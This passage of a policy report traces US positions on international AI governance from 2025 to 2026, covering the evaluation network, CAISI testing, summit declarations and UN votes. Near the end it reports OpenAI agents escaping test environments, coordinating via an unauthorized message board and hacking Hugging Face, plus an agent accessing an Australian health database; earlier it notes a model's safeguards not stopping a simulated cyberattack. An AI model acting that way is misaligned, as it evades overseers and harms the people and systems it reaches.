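In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the network's long-term priorities. The new name also suited the US administration, which had removed "safety" from its own institute's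 name six months earlier, though Britain did not give this as a reason. Britain took on the new role of network coordinator.

The United States remained a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, when the center was still called the US AISI. NIST also gives new reasons for staying, saying that CAISI takes part to promote testing practices that support innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence."

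In February 2026 the members published their agreement that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), the members had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose when a full account of a dangerous ability might help someone copy it.

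The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first full guide to good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the same ten members. The guide builds most directly on NIST AI 800-2, an American document that CAISI drafted. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the follow-up papers on the open questions.

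The United States still takes part, but at the level of technical staff. In 2024 a cabinet secretary gave the opening speech and two departments acted as hosts. By 2026 the United States contributed mainly technical drafts, which other members built into shared guidance. This gives it real influence over the content, but it is a smaller role than the chair. Washington has not joined a published joint test since Trump's first weeks in office.

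### CAISI's work with Britain and with developers

CAISI has done much more outside the network. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model four days later, after which no government could have recalled it.

One of their tests was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the simulated company had no active defenders. The bilateral channel from 2024 therefore still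 works, and it has so far worked faster than the ten members together.

At home, CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine. The new agreements are voluntary, like the earlier ones, and also support testing in classified settings. Their place in federal policy is uncertain. Trump's June 2026 order offers the government early access to models, but Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this access will feed into CAISI's tests or run alongside them.

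The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order on the term. One director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The difference in funding may help explain why Britain, rather than the United States, coordinates the network.

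The center still publishes some research, although the same Associated Press article describes it as having stopped. NIST lists new drafts from the center, including one open for public comment until February 2027, and an item on a Chinese model released in August 2026. But the models named in NIST's list of assessments since the center's first rebranding in 2025 are all Chinese, so the list does not show how the center rates unreleased American models.

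In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the technology news site The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some of the center's critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The move would put senior staff of the network's American member under Kratsios, who rejected "centralized control" of AI at the Security Council.

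### Durability and authority

One argument for basing international cooperation on technical bodies is that such cooperation survives a change of government better than a treaty organization would. The American experience partly supports this. Trump's administration remained in the two-month-old network it inherited, which Biden's cabinet had promoted as a safety effort. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, as did the joint testing with Britain. A task force on AI and national security, which the US AISI had announced at the San Francisco meeting, grew to include more than ten federal agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

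Staying in the network was easy, though, partly because membership required so little. The United States could skip a joint test without breaking a promise, and it could give its membership a new purpose without asking anyone. If the network had been a treaty organization, its purposes would have been written into a text that other countries had also ratified. The Trump administration would have had to accept those purposes, negotiate a change or leave, and it might well have left. The looser form kept the United States in the network but also let it decide on its own what its membership was for.

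Treaty bodies can also last a long time. The United States has stayed in the IAEA under presidents of both parties, while Trump left the Paris climate agreement, which never had the Senate's approval. Whether each new administration thinks an institution benefits the United States seems to matter more than the institution's legal form. The network gives CAISI a way to spread American testing methods, regular contact with the EU office that regulates American companies, and a forum without China. But a single change of government, less than two years ago, is thin evidence for any general rule.

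The main objection to the network is that it has no authority. It cannot require a company to submit a model, delay a release or explain an accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the San Francisco meeting that testing of advanced models should be mandatory, but only governments can require it. The network's joint tests have focused on testing methods, often using models that anyone could download. The national institutes have done the pre-release testing of the most advanced systems, with the developers' permission.

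The network also covers few countries. It has had the same ten members since its launch. They represent about 35 of the UN's 193 member states, even when every EU country is counted separately. India hosted an AI summit in 2026 but is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

The members also do not have equal say. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. For the test of agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them and scored them by its own methods. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Money does not fully explain the division of labor, since there is no record of Canada running models either. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run them.

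A small group may still be the right place to work out methods. Three institutes needed weeks of meetings to agree on how to grade math problems, and 193 governments would probably not have been faster. But methods only constrain developers once a body with legal power adopts them. The EU's AI Office is the member best placed to do that, because it already oversees rules for frontier models. If it expected American companies to follow the network's guidance, the network would have some force for the first time, and CAISI would have to decide whether this was the kind of foreign regulation it has been instructed to resist.

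## International summits and Vice President Vance's Paris speech

Lutnick's order to resist foreign regulation of American AI repeated a demand that Vice President JD Vance had made four months earlier. At the Paris AI Action Summit on February 11, 2025, Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. The United States did not sign the summit's closing statement.

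The Paris summit was the third in a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. At each one, the host asks the other governments to sign a statement. The statements are not legally binding, so a government that refuses to sign is usually objecting to what the statement implies.

| Text | American decision | What it asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Signed under Biden | Cooperation on the risks of advanced AI |
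| Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | Signed under Biden | Cooperation on safety research |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | Refused under Trump | Broad principles on access, sustainability and governance |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Endorsed under Trump | Nothing specific |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Not signed under Trump | Common evaluation methods, incident warnings, protection for whistleblowers |

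### What Biden's government accepted

At Bletchley, 28 countries including the United States warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They promised to work together to keep AI trustworthy and "human-centric", according to *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), a New York Times report. By including unintentional harm, the warning covered accidents and systems that escape their developers' control as well as attacks by bad actors.

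In Seoul six months later, the United States joined a leaders' declaration, which had attached to it the statement of intent that led to the safety-institute network. AI companies made separate promises there, called the Frontier Safety Commitments. Biden's officials therefore left two declarations and a small technical network, but no obligation that would have constrained Trump in Paris.

### Vance's four commitments

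Vance had been in office for three weeks when he spoke in Paris. He opened by changing the subject from safety, the theme of the Bletchley summit, to what he called "AI opportunity." The full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), has him making four commitments:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be other countries' partner of choice.
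- The administration would encourage growth and avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."
- American AI would stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a tool for authoritarian censorship.
- AI policy would favor workers, who would get "a seat at the table" in major federal decisions.

The first commitment shaped most of what followed abroad. Vance said the United States did not want to go it alone, but he promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in America with chips designed and made there. He offered other countries a partnership in using the technology, but no say in how companies develop it.

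Vance's argument against safety rules was partly about competition. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. This suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and large companies can afford lawyers that start-ups can't. His argument is less convincing against rules that cover only frontier models, because lawmakers can exempt anyone who does not train one.

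Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands." The analogy leaves out the unintentional harm that the Bletchley Declaration mentions, since a sword does nothing by itself. Vance added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters," but he did not say which concerns would remain.

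### A request for international regimes

Summaries of the speech tend to omit Vance's statement that, to build trust with its partners, the United States needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI technology and not strangle it. Nover (2025) wrote in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance put innovation above regulation and "international accords". That describes the tone fairly, but Vance attacked one kind of regulation and did not reject every international regime.

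How much Vance conceded depends on what he meant by "international". Two minutes later he complained of "onerous international rules," and his examples were European Union laws. If he meant "foreign", he was asking other governments to write friendlier laws at home, and may not have been thinking of a common institution. His words would still allow for a common institution that helped the industry, such as an agreement between governments to accept each other's test results, which was already one of the hopes behind the safety-institute network.

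Vance did not mention the UN, a treaty or an inspection agency, so his speech is poor evidence that the administration had already ruled them out. Kratsios ruled them out seven months later at the Security Council.

### Warnings to Europe and about authoritarian partners

Vance said the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal content and disinformation, had burdened American firms with "massive regulations". He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left small firms to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users instead.

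Vance did not name the EU's AI Act, although its first provisions had started to apply nine days earlier. He drew his evidence from laws on privacy and online speech instead. The cost of complying with the GDPR is some evidence of what happens when a law covers almost every business with European customers, but it is much weaker evidence of what testing a handful of frontier models would cost.

Vance also criticized European energy policy. He said that AI needs reliable power and semiconductors, and that too many of America's friends were "deindustrializing" and driving reliable power off their grids. He invited other countries to follow the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations," which was softer than his warning about American companies. London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance speech on AI* recounts that his criticism went well beyond AI days later in Munich, where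 he accused European politicians of controlling free speech and losing authority over immigration.

Vance also warned against buying technology from authoritarian governments. He said they had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the administration would block such efforts and protect American chips from theft. Partnership with these governments, he said, "never pays off" and means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master." He didn't name China, but his examples were cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, both of which Chinese companies export widely.

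In this part of the speech, Vance called for more cooperation with allies to "strengthen and extend" the protections around American technology. The administration opposed foreign constraints on American companies but was willing to organize constraints on rivals.

### The statement that Washington and London refused

France's text at the AI Action Summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covered only civilian uses of AI. The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, make AI open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and avoid market concentration. They also wanted AI to be good for workers and the environment, and they wanted to coordinate international governance better. About 60 countries signed, including China and the summit's co-host, India.

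The United States avoided no legal obligation by refusing. The title page of the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that officials in Brussels were treating the text as a non-binding instrument a week before the summit. The wording was not a surprise either, since by February 7 the Council had a version ready for adoption that differed from the previous one only by "a minor update in the title."

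The administration offered little public explanation, and Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. The administration most likely objected to the statement's themes. It did not want words like "inclusive", "sustainable" and "the planet" in its AI policy, and a year later Kratsios listed "climate or equity" among the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that he said serve as excuses for centralization. The administration may also have objected to the passage on international governance. Timing could have played a part too, since France had done most of the preparation for the summit while Biden was in office.

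Britain also declined to sign, but its stated reason was nearly the opposite, that the statement did too little. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said the government did not know the American reasons.

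### Critics and defenders of the speech

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave Europe's answer at the Paris summit, saying that AI "has to be safe," according to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). European leaders were also courting investment, so the dispute was partly about whether rules deter investors or reassure the public enough to adopt AI.

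Safety researchers mostly criticized the summit as a whole. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety prepared for the summit, said leaders had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity. Their criticism applies to the French hosts as well as to Vance, because France had moved the agenda from safety toward investment and access before he arrived.

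Vance's defenders praised the same things the researchers disliked. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of European precaution. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

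A government can promote AI and still study how it fails, though the defenders have a point that a summit devoted only to danger leaves out most of what governments, especially poorer ones, want from AI. Three months earlier in San Francisco, Raimondo had argued that safety builds trust and that trust speeds adoption. If she was right, Vance was wrong to treat safety and opportunity as alternatives. The administration later moved partway toward her view, at least on domestic rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios named a lack of trust as one of two main limits on American adoption of AI, and said that policy frameworks, including regulatory ones, were necessary to earn that trust.

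### New Delhi: rejecting governance, endorsing a declaration

Kratsios led the American delegation to the next summit, India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. On February 20 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," a point he said the administration had made many times. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the leaders had yet to issue their statement.

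In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it concerns the needs of particular people. He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also complained that the summits had changed their titles from "safety" to "action" to "impact" without changing much else, and that forums such as the UN Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear."

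Kratsios also drew a different lesson from nuclear history than Altman, who had cited the IAEA to the Senate as a model of successful control. Kratsios saw nuclear power as a source of abundance that fearful governments had abandoned for decades, and he did not want AI to go the same way. Both readings can be true, since countries still built reactors under international inspection, and public fear of reactors had causes that had little to do with inspections.

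Kratsios offered American technology instead of common rules. "Real AI sovereignty," he said, means owning and using the best available systems, and he strongly implied that these were American. He announced financing from several federal agencies, help for foreign companies to join the American supply chain, industry-led standards for AI agents, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps. One source of money was a new fund at the World Bank, so the administration evidently did not object to an international institution helping to pay for AI exports.

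The next day the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls this "noteworthy" after the US refusal in Paris. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations as endorsers. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

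A text that all of these governments could accept was never likely to ask much of them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. For most of its projects, the endorsers only "take note", a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without committing anyone to support it. These projects include:

- a charter on wider access to computing and other AI resources
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices
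- a network of institutions that use AI for science
- a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another

No government has to join, fund or report on any of them. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as producing much investment but few binding commitments, which disappointed those who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance.

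The declaration mentions neither "governance" nor "safety", which helps explain why Washington could sign it. It discusses "secure" and "robust" AI, industry-led measures, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The environmental section is about energy efficiency, and the preamble promises international cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty." It is unclear whether American diplomats asked for any of this wording, but it suited them. The February 10 draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final text, so the wording was in place before Kratsios spoke.

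Kratsios's speech and the US signature are compatible if "global governance" means a body with authority over national policy. They are harder to reconcile if he meant the phrase more broadly. He had told his audience not to join "purely symbolic" international efforts, and a critic could fairly say that his government joined one a day later. By endorsing the text, the United States also gave mild recognition to several new international arrangements, though these are among the weakest kinds and none has authority over governments.

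### The Paris Call of November 2026

The most recent text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, went further than earlier ones. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video to agree on it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. China did not sign either.

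The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six initial signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Britain had refused to sign another French text on AI the year before.

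Unlike the New Delhi Declaration, the Paris Call deals directly with frontier models, including the risk that people lose control of them. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating these models, publish findings that are not sensitive, and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed alongside foreign governments, but the United States government declined to join.

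That list only partly supports Vance's suspicion of incumbents. OpenAI and Microsoft are incumbents, but Google and Meta did not sign, while much smaller companies such as Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs did.

The commitments are still weak. The declaration provides for outside evaluation of models only "where appropriate" and sets no shared limits on acceptable risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the version on the French presidency's website, lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version Canada published omits the word. The text does not provide for inspectors. The signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they create no new body for this and only see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

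Parts of the Call are close to what Washington already does. The signatories recognize the role of the safety-institute network, to which the United States belongs, and the United States had proposed an incident channel to China in September. Other parts would have been harder for the administration to accept. Signatories commit to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life cycle, with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, subject to independent evaluation and those authorities' oversight. In the United States, early government access to new models was still voluntary, and the White House had not settled its internal dispute over how much oversight to have, so signing would have meant taking a side.

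## The Trump administration at the United Nations

The Trump administration has responded in two ways to AI texts it objects to in the UN General Assembly. It has kept quiet and let a text pass, and it has asked for a recorded vote, which shows how many countries agree with it. Staying out is harder in the Assembly than at a summit because a draft passes by consensus unless a government asks for a vote. At a summit, a government can leave a statement unsigned, as the United States did in Paris in 2025 and again in 2026.

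In New York in September 2025 and again in September 2026, American officials rejected global governance of AI. They have responded less consistently to individual texts. They let one pass without comment, lost the vote on another by 117 to 2, and lost the vote on a third alongside 56 other countries.

| Date | Text | For, against, abstaining | American position | Others voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
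| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the UN scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Did not ask for a vote | None |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Britain, France, Russia and five others |
| December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
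| February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel's 40 members | 117, 2, 2 | Asked for the vote, then voted against | Paraguay |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (committee stage) | 79, 57, 47 (Russian media say 42) | Against | EU countries, Britain, Canada, Japan and others |

General Assembly resolutions on subjects like these do not bind governments, and no country has a veto there. An American vote against a resolution therefore expresses US policy but does not, on its own, block adoption.

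### Consensus in August 2025

On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the UN scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue. Members had promised both in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier, and Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations over the details. The panel's 40 experts report every year on the opportunities, risks and impact of AI. The Dialogue is open to governments, companies, scientists and civil society, and excludes military uses. CSIS described the resolution as a compromise on the "minimum common denominator."

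No government asked for a vote. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports speeches on the AI text by Iraq, for a large group of developing countries, and Denmark, for the European Union, but no American statement on AI.

The American delegation was willing to vote alone that morning. It requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1. The American delegate called the text a "pro forma exercise" that distracted the UN from peace and security. She could also have requested a recorded vote on the AI resolution, which came up a little earlier in the meeting.

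It is unclear why she did not. The administration already had a policy on the subject. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized many international efforts on AI for promoting "burdensome regulations." The delegation may have thought it was not worth opposing a panel that only writes reports and a forum that only holds meetings, or the question may not yet have reached senior officials.

### Two speeches in two days

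In his address to the General Assembly on September 23, 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975, has never had inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. Trump did not explain how the system would work or who would run it.

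The next day Kratsios spoke in a Security Council debate on AI, chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, includes his full statement and the requests he was answering. Guterres had asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Yoshua Bengio had said that any agreement on AI would need technology to verify compliance, because countries may not trust each other.

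Kratsios said the United States totally rejected any attempt by an international body to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Centralized control suggests an authority that can give orders, while many diplomats would also use "global governance" for a yearly meeting. Kratsios mentioned neither the new panel nor the Dialogue, so he did not say which term applied to them. He also did not mention the verification system that Trump had proposed a day earlier.

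Kratsios told the Council that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence, create destabilizing effects," and strengthen systems of political control. He proposed a national response, in which the United States would hold its national security systems to American law on privacy and civil liberties and would not let "bureaucratic management" determine how the technology spread. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he considered dangers to progress.

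He mostly offered other countries a chance to buy American technology. The administration wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard" and would help allies and trade partners "build their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology." A new export program would support sales of complete packages of AI technology. The administration would otherwise rely on "dealmaking and diplomacy," and he urged the other Council members to take the same approach. This offer does little for a government that worries about how American companies develop their models.

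In their speeches, Trump wanted to use AI to check compliance with a treaty, while Kratsios did not want a treaty to govern AI. These positions are consistent if AI is only a tool, but they are harder to reconcile in practice. Other governments would trust an AI verification system only if they could examine its models, agree on tests, and settle disputes about the results. A system that met Trump's condition of trust would therefore need some common rules for AI, at least for that purpose.

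CSIS wrote that the United States was alone in pushing back that week. That is true of global governance in general, but Russia also raised objections in the Security Council. Its delegate could not see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fitted the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states were overrepresented there. Russia's objection was to the forum, and it later promoted UN work on AI in the General Assembly, where Western countries are a minority. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a "central role" for the UN and welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue.

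The UN launched the Global Dialogue in New York on September 25. The United States did not attend, although Microsoft and Meta did.

### Three votes on military AI

In December 2025, the United States voted against three texts on AI that the General Assembly adopted from its First Committee, which considers questions of arms and security before the full Assembly votes on them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the countries that voted against each text.

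The first text demanded that governments maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Nine countries voted against it, including every nuclear power recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except China, and 44 abstained. The United States was therefore not unusual among nuclear powers in opposing the text, and the vote probably reflects how these powers react to other states' demands about their arsenals more than their views on AI.

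The second text is harder to explain as a defense of American freedom of action, because it mainly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva about military uses of AI. South Korea and the Netherlands, both American allies, had introduced the first resolution on this subject a year earlier. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against the 2025 text. Under Biden, the United States had spent two years collecting endorsements for its own declaration on responsible military AI.

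The third text called on the parties to an existing convention on conventional weapons to finish the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations." The American vote follows directly from Kratsios's position, since the process might end in a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots notes in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the First Committee had now adopted a resolution on the subject three years running. Support grew from 156 votes in the committee to 164 in the full Assembly, partly because more countries took part.

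No NATO member except the United States voted against the second or third text, although Poland and Türkiye abstained on the third. Russia and North Korea voted with the United States all three times. The three governments didn't need to share other goals to vote together, because each would rather not have the General Assembly discuss limits on its weapons.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them linked to the UN. None of the 66 existed mainly to govern AI, but they included the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the United States had helped found and that has issued joint statements on AI and human rights.

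The list also included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, climate science's closest counterpart to the UN scientific panel on AI. The administration's objections to climate policy are enough to explain that decision, without any reference to AI. But the decision suggests that the administration gives little weight to the argument that an expert body is harmless if it only reviews evidence.

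An earlier withdrawal probably matters more for AI. In July 2025 the administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, at the end of 2026. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency helped choose the scientific panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates.

The administration kept the United States in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, whose secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. The ITU develops technical standards, including work on how to benchmark AI, and runs the yearly AI for Good summit. Its AI work is closer to the interests of American industry than that of any other UN agency. The ITU also helped select the scientific panel, which the administration was about to oppose.

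### The vote on the panel's members

In February 2026 the General Assembly only had to approve the 40 people whom Guterres had recommended for the scientific panel. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* confirms these numbers. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

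The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, expressed a "strong objection to the establishment" of the panel "as currently constituted." She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

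The US objection came six months after the Assembly established the panel. The United States could have asked for a vote on creating it but didn't. The February vote decided only who would serve on the panel, and the UN's summary does not record a US complaint about any of the members. Two of the 40 were Americans, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026): Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Two others were Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the US vote did not affect Kumar's and Palmer's seats.

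The panel has no power to make rules, so Lovelace's charge that the UN was trying to "regulate" does not describe it. The charge could be a reasonable prediction, because supporters of the two bodies hope they will lead to common rules. Spain's delegate said after the vote that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself." A government that rejects such frameworks has some reason to oppose the first steps toward them, but it would have had the same reason in August.

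The vote left the United States more isolated than any other decision in the table. Israel, which had voted with the United States on all three military texts, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, as did Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea. Ukraine also supported the panel and abstained only because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian state institutions. Britain welcomed the panel but urged its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

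At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit without a vote. The unit looks for waste and duplication in the UN system. His appointment suggests that the administration still wants Americans in UN bodies whose work it values.

### Geneva in July 2026

The United States sent a working-level delegation to the first full session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, five months after calling the Dialogue an overreach. Katie Strickland of OSTP spoke about adopting AI, economic growth, and deployment that preserves liberty. Tanner and colleagues do not report that she repeated the February objection. Attending did not require the administration to compromise its principles, and it let the United States put its case to every other UN member, an opportunity it had given up by missing the launch.

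Her subject seems to have been well chosen. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organizers had received beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments came to Geneva wanting to know how to get and use AI. The United States proposed that they buy it from American companies, which would not satisfy a country that wanted to develop its own.

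The scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work. This weakens the American charge that the UN was trying to regulate through the panel. However, the experts warned in the report that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear, which is an argument for precaution.

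### The speeches of September 2026

By September 2026, AI had become a main subject of the General Assembly's annual speeches. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

In his speech on September 22, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A year earlier, he had hoped that the UN would help with his verification system. He also said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping days later, and their governments were working on an arrangement to tell each other about AI incidents, so his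 hostility to oversight by international bodies evidently did not extend to every agreement with a rival.

The following day France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility of people losing control of it. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI was making expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also spoke. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) contrasted their appeals with Trump's speech.

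Recent incidents made the discussion less theoretical than in 2025. As the General Assembly opened, the UN scientific panel published a brief on AI agents that described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

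Kratsios answered the calls for restraint by saying that rapid progress in AI was no reason for international controls, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026). He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." This was a little more precise than his 2025 statement, because he objected to the drift and treated dialogue itself as acceptable. That position matches the American decision to attend in Geneva.

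His answer about speed did not deal with the Australian case. A system made by OpenAI, an American company, had entered an Australian government database, so Australia had an interest in how the company tests its agents, however fast the technology was advancing. Congress or the administration can address this through American law if they choose, but Australia has no say in whether they do, which is the usual argument for an international arrangement.

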